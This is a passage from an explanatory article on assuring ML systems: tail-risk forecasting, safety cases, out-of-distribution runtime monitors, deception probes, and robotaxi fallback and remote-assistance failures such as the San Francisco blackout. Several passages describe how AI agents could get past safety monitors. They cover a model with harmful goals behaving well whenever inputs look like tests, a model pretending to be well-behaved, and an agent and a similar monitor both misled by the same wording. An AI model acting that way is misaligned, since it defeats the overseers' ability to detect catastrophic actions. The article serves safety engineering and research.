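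Ten points are few for such a long extrapolation. If the top query in the example had an elicitation probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 340. A different random sample of 1,000 queries could easily make that much difference. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, though they argue that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on their chart. In one application, the forecasts tended to be too high, increasingly so for longer extrapolations, which suggests that the line may bend.

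### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Developers also use red teams to look for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train the model until those inputs no longer do. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour. Users may try things that the red team did not, and attackers may put in more effort than the red team could. A capable model with harmful goals might also behave well on inputs that looked like tests. If catastrophic inputs are rare enough, no feasible search will find one.

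If a red team generates a million inputs by a fixed procedure and none causes a catastrophe, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the catastrophe rate for inputs generated that way. That rate may still be far too high for a catastrophe.

The centre proposes to treat the red team's procedure as a distribution of inputs and to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the structure of the network, even if nobody has found a catastrophic input. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features of the model are strongly active at once. If each feature is strongly active for one input in 100, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

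This calculation depends mostly on the independence assumption, as did the one for landings at night in rain with a tilted camera. If one unusual kind of request activates all 20 features and makes up a billionth of the inputs, the true probability is at least 10^−9, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10^31.

A more systematic version works through the network layer by layer. It describes the inputs by a bell curve in many dimensions, with an average for each value and a measure of how the values vary together. At each layer, it calculates how the layer changes the curve and replaces the result, which is usually no longer bell-shaped, with the closest bell curve. It then uses the final bell curve to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

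The centre gives an example of a relation that the approximation loses between layers. One layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), which is "yes" for half of all inputs, and passes on both x and the answer. The next layer calculates h(x) again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, so the true probability of agreement is 1. But the approximation can't represent how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two answers as independent and gives an estimate of one half. The interval calculation for the tiny network lost a relation in the same way, but that error only made the bound too loose. Here, the error can make the estimate too high or too low.

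The Alignment Research Center says its early experiments had not outperformed methods based on importance sampling, and it considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed. Accurate estimates for every possible network are probably infeasible, since the general problem is at least as hard as some that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The centre instead aims to distinguish a model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm from one that could cause it only by accident. The first should have a much higher probability of catastrophe, so even a rough estimate might be enough. This also requires a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and nobody yet knows how to build one that a more capable model could not deceive.

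### Black swans and fault tolerance

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "black swan" to mean a rare input that causes an AI system to misbehave catastrophically. Such an input may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. For example, an input that arrives once in 100 million queries has a 1% chance of appearing in an evaluation of a million queries. A service that handles a billion queries a day would receive it about ten times daily.

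Testing alone can't verify the failure rates that a safety case may need. Clymer and colleagues want a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the whole deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. If a deployment has N queries and any of them could cause a catastrophe, the rate per query must be below 0.001/N. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3,000N test queries without a catastrophe, which is 3,000 times as many queries as in the deployment itself.

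One way around this problem is fault tolerance, which means designing the system so that one component's failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an agent proposes a catastrophic action once in a million tasks, and a separate monitor misses one such action in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the agent to fail, a catastrophic action gets through once in a billion tasks. The developer can measure both rates with far fewer trials than measuring their product would take, provided it can produce enough catastrophic proposals to test the monitor.

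In the framework of Clymer and colleagues, developers first assess whether each part of the system, such as an agent with its monitor, could cause a catastrophe by itself, and then whether several parts could do so together. The second assessment is harder because copies of the same model share weaknesses, so an input that misleads one copy may mislead many others. If the monitor is a similar model, the wording that misled the agent may mislead it too. At worst, the monitor misses all of the agent's failures, and the system's failure rate returns to one in a million.

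For systems that could cause a catastrophe and must be trusted not to, Clymer and colleagues suggest other arguments. A developer might show that the system would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless it was only pretending to be well-behaved, and then show that it is not pretending. Or the developer might examine the system's internal workings to determine whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expect both approaches to need fundamental advances in research.

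### When the inputs change

All of these estimates are for a stated distribution of inputs, and they apply in use only if that distribution matches the inputs the system receives. In driving simulations, testers reweight each collision using an assumed frequency in real traffic, so any error in that frequency carries over to the estimate. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source, and they did not test what happens when the sources differ.

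A small mismatch between the queries in evaluation and deployment can make the forecast far too low. If a new kind of query makes up one in 10,000 and elicits the behaviour one time in ten, the average failure rate in the earlier example rises from 1.3 to about 11 in a million, and the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries rises from 12% to 68%. Even if such queries already existed at the time of the first evaluation, a sample of 1,000 had a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then all have come from ordinary queries, much as a river's record may contain floods from ordinary rain fronts but none from a tropical cyclone.

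The change may also be deliberate. Clymer and colleagues give the example of users who together put more effort into bypassing a model's safeguards than its evaluators did. An attacker who finds a wording that works one time in ten will send it again and share it, so its frequency last month does not predict its frequency next month. A forecast fitted to last month's queries assumes the attacker has not changed tactics.

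Developers can narrow the gap by sampling from recent use. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past queries or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast during deployment as new queries come in. A rising maximum elicitation probability could then warn of a failure before it happens. This works for gradual changes but gives little warning of abrupt ones. It also can't be used to estimate how many kinds of input are still to come, so the forecast doesn't include the unseen rate. For example, a robotaxi company could estimate its collision rate on dry roads precisely and still not know how its cars would handle their first flooded street.

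## Detecting inputs outside the envelope

A robotaxi has to detect its first flooded street before it can respond. Engineers use two kinds of runtime monitor for this.

A parameter monitor compares measurements such as altitude, light or speed with the limits in the ODD. An out-of-distribution monitor scores how much an input differs from the training data. The snow-covered pad met every limit in the landing camera's ODD, so only an out-of-distribution monitor might raise an alarm. If the motorway-only car turns onto a dry country road, the images resemble the training data, and only a check against a map reveals that the car has left its ODD.

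### A monitor tested in flight

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center built both kinds for the drone that stands in for an air taxi and looks for people at its landing spot. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight test. The neural network's ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, over a set area of an airfield. The team based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement.

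The parameter monitor has four sub-monitors. The altitude monitor subtracts the mapped ground elevation from the drone's satellite-measured altitude. The speed and camera-angle monitors compare sensor readings with fixed limits. The fourth is a geofence, which checks that the drone stays inside its permitted areas. It also substitutes for a check on the image background, which is hard to measure. Grass, trees and cars appear in the background once the drone leaves the airfield.

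The out-of-distribution monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

An image of a single shade of grey has zero entropy. The team set the limits by looking at how each property varies across the training images and where there are too few examples to trust the network. A safety switch treats the network's detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor has raised an alarm.

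In October 2022 the team flew the drone 12 times over the same waypoints, with mannequins in place of people. On six flights they deliberately broke an ODD limit by flying too high, too low or too fast, or with the camera tilted by 45°. The team hand-labelled 587 images picked at random from the 6,993 recorded.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct (precision) | Share of mannequins found (recall) |
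|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

The limits therefore separate conditions in which the network works well from those in which it works badly. But the size of the gain depends on the test plan, because half the flights were deliberately outside the ODD. A fleet that seldom left its ODD would gain much less. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and even a perfect ODD monitor would not have prevented those misses.

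For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the images. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera vertical, within all the limits that the parameter monitor checks. Brightness, saturation and entropy also hardly changed. Only the edges measure did. It was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so any threshold between those values would have separated them. A light smear of dirt might be harder to detect than three layers of tape. The team had chosen the four properties after interviewing experts on perception, and without edges on the list the monitor would have missed the blur.

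*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), from a follow-on project, uses one formal model of the ODD both to generate test scenarios and to build the monitor. Its simulations include rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, which the flight test left out.

### How to score an unfamiliar input

The monitor raises an alarm if the score S(x) of an input x reaches a threshold λ. Most researchers calculate this score from a neural network rather than from hand-chosen properties.

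The simplest score uses output confidence. A classifier produces a raw value z for each class and turns these values into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats an input as suspicious if the network's highest class probability is low. Raw output values of 2, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 67%. Values of 5, 1 and 0 give 98%, and so do 12, 8 and 7, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the values. A later method, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum of the values' exponentials, which is 5.0 for 5, 1 and 0 and 12.0 for 12, 8 and 7, so it also reflects the size of the raw values. Both methods can fail because networks are often confident about inputs unlike any in their training data.

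Distance methods use the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the training average, allowing for how the features vary together. For two features a and b with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, it is

d = √[(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)]

If ρ is 0.9, an input at (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1 and one at (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, although both are the same straight-line distance from the centre. The second distance is larger because the input combines ordinary values in an unusual way. Engineers can instead measure the distance to the nearest training examples, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data.

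Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from that list. Engineers train the network only on familiar images, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the difference between the original and the copy. The method is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and it may miss plain images, such as a pad under smooth snow, because they are easy to rebuild.

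Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different starting points and use their disagreement as the score. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. They may still agree on a wrong answer if their shared data have a gap. Five networks also need about five times the computation of one. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles good enough for verification but not for most safety-critical monitoring in operation.

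### Detection before and after deployment

Out-of-distribution scores are useful before a system goes into service. In Hodge and colleagues' life cycle, engineers first write a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. While they collect data, the scores help them find gaps in the dataset and images that do not belong. During training and verification, high scores inside the ODD show where the model is weak, so they can collect more data there or narrow the ODD.

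In operation, a monitor has to check groups of inputs as well as single ones. A lighting failure in a warehouse changes every image at once, but the plants around a farm robot grow so slowly that no image differs much from the previous day's. Comparing a month of images with the training data can reveal this slow change. It can also reveal a new mix of familiar conditions, such as when a car starts doing half its driving on wet roads. Such a shift may require retraining both the model and the monitor, and revising the safety case.

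Hodge and colleagues also report that detection can fail when a new object has the same texture or shape as a familiar one, because their features are alike even though their meanings differ. Wrong labels in the training data make detection worse too. In a comparison of 20 methods, many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had misclassified.

Benchmarks confirm that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), with a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, had an AUROC of 0.9997 for handwritten digits but only 0.84 for photographs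 from the similar CIFAR-10 collection. One older method listed in *BootOOD* (2025) had an AUROC of 0.47 on similar images, slightly worse than guessing.

The best method also changes with the task. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods on a large image collection and found that none was best on every dataset. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), one method was excellent at rejecting images very different from the training images but weak on similar ones, and several others showed the reverse pattern. For agents trained by trial and reward, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) concludes that engineers must decide whether good ranking, few false alarms or a quick alarm matters most.

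### When almost every alarm is false

AUROC does not depend on how often exits happen, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside the envelope, and a monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, 100 are outside. The monitor detects 95 of them and misses 5. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, if π is the share of inputs outside the envelope, T the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate,

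share of alarms that are real = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of unfamiliar inputs than a system would meet in use. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more exits. The next table assumes that the scores of inputs inside and outside the envelope follow two bell curves of equal width.

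| False-alarm rate | Exits detected | Exits missed per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 40 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 38% | 62 | 10 | 79% |

For most alarms to be real, the engineers would have to accept missing about half of the exits. This estimate is optimistic, because the monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.998, far above the 0.84 for similar photographs. If the scores of ordinary inputs have a heavy tail, the threshold has to rise further for each reduction in false alarms, and the monitor misses more exits.

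A camera makes the problem worse by producing many inputs. At 15 frames a second, the drone's maximum rate, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 7 seconds. Engineers could require three alarms in a row, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. If the frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen only once in a million frames. Parameter monitors raise fewer false alarms. An altimeter accurate to a metre will wrongly report a breach of a 50-metre limit only when the aircraft is already close to 50 metres.

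Monitors for AI agents show the same effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed tasks on a set in which 87% of the runs were failures, and nearly all its alarms were correct. With a 10% false-alarm rate and a 63% detection rate, only a quarter of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. If staff get too many false alarms, they may start to ignore real ones (alarm fatigue). The paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms the staff can handle, but the number of undetected failures then depends on staffing.

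F is an average over different kinds of ordinary input, so it changes with the mix. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that T and F carry over from one pool of inputs to another, but measuring them once and recalculating the share of real alarms for each deployment may not be enough. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), attacks made up 2% of an agent's runs. When all the other runs were plainly harmless, 12% of one detector's alarms were real, but when they were all harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks, only 4% were. A false-alarm rate measured on plainly harmless inputs can therefore be too low for a deployment where more of the harmless inputs resemble attacks.

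### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold that limits false alarms without assuming bell curves or any other shape for the scores. Engineers set aside n familiar inputs as calibration data and calculate their scores. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores of at least s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most ε. With 999 calibration inputs and ε = 1%, it does so when the new score is among the ten highest of the 1,000 scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000. *iDECODe* (2022) uses this rule for out-of-distribution detection. A guaranteed rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs, because with n calibration inputs p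 cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1).

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) addresses this limitation. For one particular set of 999 inputs, the actual rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. To be 90% confident that it is at most 1%, the engineers should raise an alarm only for scores above the sixth-highest calibration score, rather than the tenth, though this stricter threshold misses more exits. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding such thresholds.

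This guarantee does not limit missed exits. To limit them, engineers have to calibrate on examples of failure, as *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) did with sets of 50 unsafe runs. The miss rate in testing stayed below the guaranteed limit, but that limit applies only to failures like those in the calibration data.

Both guarantees also require the calibration data and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that changing their order would not change their joint probability. Suppose the air-taxi company calibrates its monitor on landings between April and September. In January the low sun casts long shadows, and ordinary images get higher scores than the calibration images did. The false-alarm rate could then be far above 1%, even though the company followed the procedure correctly.

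A bound can also be too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns limits on the cost of AI agents, calibrated a bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The bound was supposed to hold for 90% of cases but held for 98.8%, so the system would have rejected work needlessly. Adjusting the bound as results came in brought the figure back to 90.0%. This method works when the system soon receives the correct value, such as the actual cost, but a landing monitor may never get confirmation that an alarm was false. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) adds that a series of severe violations can push a vehicle out of control faster than the method adapts.

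*When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes another repair, which is to measure a quantity such as traffic density and generate artificial calibration data to match its current value. This method has the same weakness as a written ODD, because engineers have to know in advance which quantity will change.

### When detection can be learned at all

Better detectors can't remove all of these limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no single method can learn from familiar examples alone to detect unfamiliar inputs for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If the two distributions overlap, the same image can come from either. Even without overlap, detection can be impossible to learn because the training data contain no examples of what to reject. Detection is learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly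 from the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show how much a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps. If engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the engineers add examples. Without a known gap, no acceptance distance is safe, because an unfamiliar input may fall within it.

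If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the engineers can work out in advance how many examples they need. The number may be enormous. If ten examples are enough to span one feature, six features could need a million.

The damp motorway has no such gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the theoretical worst case. This is encouraging for inputs like the snow-covered pad, but less so for the damp motorway.

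### Monitors for language models

A classifier gives one answer with one set of probabilities, but a language model writes text piece by piece. *AP-OOD* (2026) therefore combines information from all the pieces of a text to detect inputs such as a recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study in which large language models detected out-of-distribution inputs without extra training.

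Such a detector could help keep a parental-leave assistant on topic, though a question about visas for a new parent would be harder to catch than a request for a recipe. The detector is less useful for a general-purpose model, because recipes and most of the wording in malicious requests are familiar to the model.

Other monitors look for bad outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs. Many use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as its input. These monitors can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes for deception had an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best probe reached 0.72 on two other datasets combined. It did worst on role-playing, where the deception was in the answer, whereas in training it was in the instructions. Another team's probe,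 used with a much larger model, scored 0.96 on the same role-playing data, so the weakness may shrink as models grow. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that a detector of invented facts also performed poorly when trained on two sets of questions and tested on a third.

### New combinations and harmless changes

Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign is hard for any of these methods to detect, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains why detectors miss such combinations. A method that scores the whole image tends to rely on a few striking features, while a method that scores small patches rates each patch as familiar and ignores how they fit together. In the paper's example, a detector trained on baskets misses a cup because its parts look like parts of a basket.

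Their own method identifies the parts of an object, then scores how each part looks and how the parts are arranged. It cut the false-positive rate by about 55% on a benchmark of fine differences, but that result is stronger evidence that it detects unusual parts than that it detects unusual combinations. The worker might still get a low score, since a passer-by resting a hand on a fixed pole forms almost the same arrangement. A distance score can detect an odd combination only if the network's features represent the relation that makes it odd. A parameter monitor would help only if the ODD excluded roadworks and the car could detect them.

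Harmless changes can cause false alarms. If an airport repaints its landing pad, every image looks new, but people on the pad may be as easy to find as before. All the detectors tested in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reacted to changes in image quality or style that left the object the same. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that all current methods perform poorly on tests that treat such images as familiar. Monitors that learn only from harmless requests to a model can also reject new requests that are safe, according to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025).

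A monitor should raise an alarm on a changed image only if the change makes the network fail. Blur can be harmless in a photograph of a dog that fills the frame, but serious in a view of a pad where a person is 10 pixels wide.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) avoids the problem by monitoring how well a robot does its task instead of how its surroundings look. During training, the method calculates a lower limit on the robot's expected performance. It raises an alarm if there is strong statistical evidence that performance in new surroundings is below that limit. When the surroundings changed in ways irrelevant to the task, this detector raised an alarm only 0.1% of the time, while two detectors based on output confidence were triggered by the change. The method has to observe poor performance before it can respond, so it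 suits a robot whose early failures do little harm, but not an air taxi whose camera must detect people on the landing pad.

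## Acting on an exit from the envelope

Detecting that a system has left its envelope prevents harm only if it leads to a safer response. A simple, verified program can override the learned component, the system can stop, or a person can assist remotely. The operator can also narrow the envelope to keep the system out of similar conditions in future. Most of the evidence on how well these responses work comes from robotaxis, which have no driver to take over and whose failures appear in public records.

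### A checker that can overrule the network

In a doer/checker design, the doer, usually the learned component, proposes an action such as a path and a speed. The checker is a separate and much simpler program that tests each proposal against fixed rules. If a proposal breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with an action engineers have already verified. Engineers can then put most of their verification effort into the checker, which may have a few thousand lines of code instead of millions of learned parameters.

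One such rule is that a car must always be able to stop within the distance it has confirmed to be clear. If v is its speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and d the clear distance, the checker requires

vt + v²/(2a) < d

At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 41 metres to stop. If the doer proposes 40 mph with only 30 metres clear, the checker brakes.

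The rule is easy to verify, but it works only if its inputs are correct. If the car can brake only half as hard on a wet road, it needs 73 metres to stop, and a checker that assumes dry tarmac will approve speeds that are too high. The checker therefore has its own operating envelope. It also needs independent evidence that the road is clear. If it relies on the doer's perception and the doer misses a pedestrian, both programs will treat the road as empty.

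Waymo's recall filings show where a checker could help. On the flooded road in April 2026, the car had already detected the water, so a rule requiring it to stop short would have been enough. In the freeway incidents that spring, cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A rule against driving between cones could correct a wrong priority, but it would not help if the car had not recognised the cones. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a checker could have used a list of closed ramps instead of the cameras.

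The checker also needs a safe action to switch to. If it stops a car from swerving between cones, the car still has to avoid the original hazard some other way, perhaps by braking hard with a lorry behind it. Engineers can add exceptions for such cases, but each one makes the checker harder to verify.

### Where a car can safely stop

A self-driving car's usual last resort is to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. This works only if there is a suitable place to stop, the car can still sense and steer well enough to reach it, and the stopped car does not create a new danger there.

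Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". A level 4 car deals with its own failures, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car may be closer to level 3 if it simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, while it waits for remote help. On this view, the company has left other road users to deal with the problem.

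A stop can come too late to be safe. On 20 May 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car in Atlanta met a flooded road during a sudden downpour, stopped completely and became stuck, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Stopping before the water would have been safe, but once the car is in the water, the safest action may be to reverse out, which requires it to judge where the water is shallower.

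Someone also has to move a car that can't move itself. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at a hearing in March 2026 that the system relied too heavily on police and firefighters to do this, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

### Four conditions for remote help

A robotaxi that is uncertain how to proceed can request help from a remote assistant. Waymo's assistants send advice, which the car normally follows. They do not take control of the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

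Remote help works only if four conditions hold. The first is that the system recognises when it needs help. The cars that drove past the closure signs in Phoenix had not recognised them, so they sent no request. Remote help therefore does not protect against an exit that the system does not detect. Sending too many requests is also a failure, because it takes up the assistants' time with scenes the car could have handled.

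The helper must also understand the scene. An assistant has to work from what the car's sensors transmit, sometimes after a delay, and may never have seen the street before. The assistant who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals got a simple question wrong.

The third condition is enough time and authority to act. A car at 65 mph covers 290 metres in ten seconds, so on a freeway it must slow down before anybody can answer. Authority is harder to settle. Smith says that during the blackout the cars may have rejected everything the assistants could suggest. NHTSA says that after the spring incidents, Waymo made its assistants better able to help when a car enters a freeway construction zone.

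Finally, the helper's errors must be contained. This partly conflicts with the third condition, because a car that rejects dangerous advice will sometimes reject good advice too. One compromise is to check advice more strictly when a mistake would do more harm. A wrong "wait" at a school bus delays a passenger, while a wrong "go" could kill a child, so the company could require a second assistant to confirm only the "go".

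Outsiders have little evidence on how well any company meets these conditions. Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies in February 2026, according to a report by his office (2026). None disclosed how often its assistants intervene (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and staff qualifications and response times varied widely. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Outsiders cannot judge that from the car's record without also knowing how often assistants intervene.

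### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there. Its software treats a dark signal as human drivers are supposed to, as a four-way stop where each driver stops and takes a turn.

At first this worked. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told the city's supervisors that the difficulty came as the outage lasted into the evening. A car at a dark signal sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

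*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops may have happened elsewhere. Robotaxis also blocked one another. Smith points out that clearing such a jam can mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent.

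KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and that the wait was 53 minutes in at least one case. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo told the state utilities commission its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow trucks worked for hours, and service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

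Outside experts first suspected that the outage had cut the mobile network between the cars and the assistants. Waymo's explanation doesn't depend on a network failure, though a weak network could have made the backlog worse. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, but the software's design contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployments, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

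### Why the queue collapsed

The dark traffic signals were arguably inside each car's envelope, since the cars had instructions for them and crossed thousands of them. But the fleet exceeded a limit on how many cars could need help at once, which does not appear in an ODD written for a single car.

A small calculation shows how suddenly such a limit takes effect. Waymo (2026) said in February that it had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 23 per 1,000. Suppose a city has 1,000 cars and 25 agents, and each request takes two minutes to answer. The agents can then handle 12.5 requests a minute. The request rates used here are hypothetical because Waymo has not published its own. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per four hours of driving, independently of the other cars. That comes to about 4 requests a minute, and fewer than one in 400,000 requests arrive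 when every agent is busy, so the team might seem too big.

Then the power fails, and 400 of the cars start to send a request after every 15 minutes of driving. If the agents could answer at once, they would receive about 26 requests a minute, twice what they can handle. The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles at the average waiting time W for which requests arrive as fast as the agents answer them:

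400/(17 + W) + 600/(242 + W) = 12.5

The 17 is 15 minutes of driving plus 2 minutes with an agent, and the 242 is the corresponding total for the other 600 cars. The solution is W ≈ 22 minutes.

| | Average wait for an agent | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 25 agents | Almost none | 8 |
| Blackout, 25 agents | 22 minutes | 300 |
| Blackout, 50 agents | 1 minute | 70 |
| Blackout, 25 agents, a request after every hour of driving | Almost none | 18 |

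About 55 of the 300 stopped cars are on streets where the lights still work, because every car joins the same queue. The real effect would probably be worse, since stopped cars block others, which may then request help too.

The team was large enough to handle independent exits, but it failed when a single cause affected 400 cars together. No amount of data from ordinary days would have revealed this problem. Doubling the team to 50 agents would nearly solve it, but 42 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Sharing agents between cities is cheaper and helps as long as the other cities are quiet.

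Reducing the number of requests is cheaper still, and Waymo did this by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The change is safe only if the confirmations were mostly unnecessary. If assistants had been catching one dangerous crossing in every thousand, cars that stop requesting confirmation will make those crossings.

A shared cause other than a blackout can also stop many vehicles at once. At least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Koopman told Axios that the San Francisco outage was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and ambulances would need the same streets. AI agents that ask staff to approve unusual actions have a similar weakness.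 If a supplier changes the format of its invoices, a thousand agents may ask for approval in the same hour, and staff who rush through the backlog may approve something they would normally question.

California has since adopted rules that address part of this, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. An order to leave will work for cars that are still moving, but it will do little for a car that is boxed in or waiting for an agent's permission to cross the next junction. A company could prepare for those cases with the mock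 disaster drills that Koopman recommends.

### Narrowing the envelope after a flood

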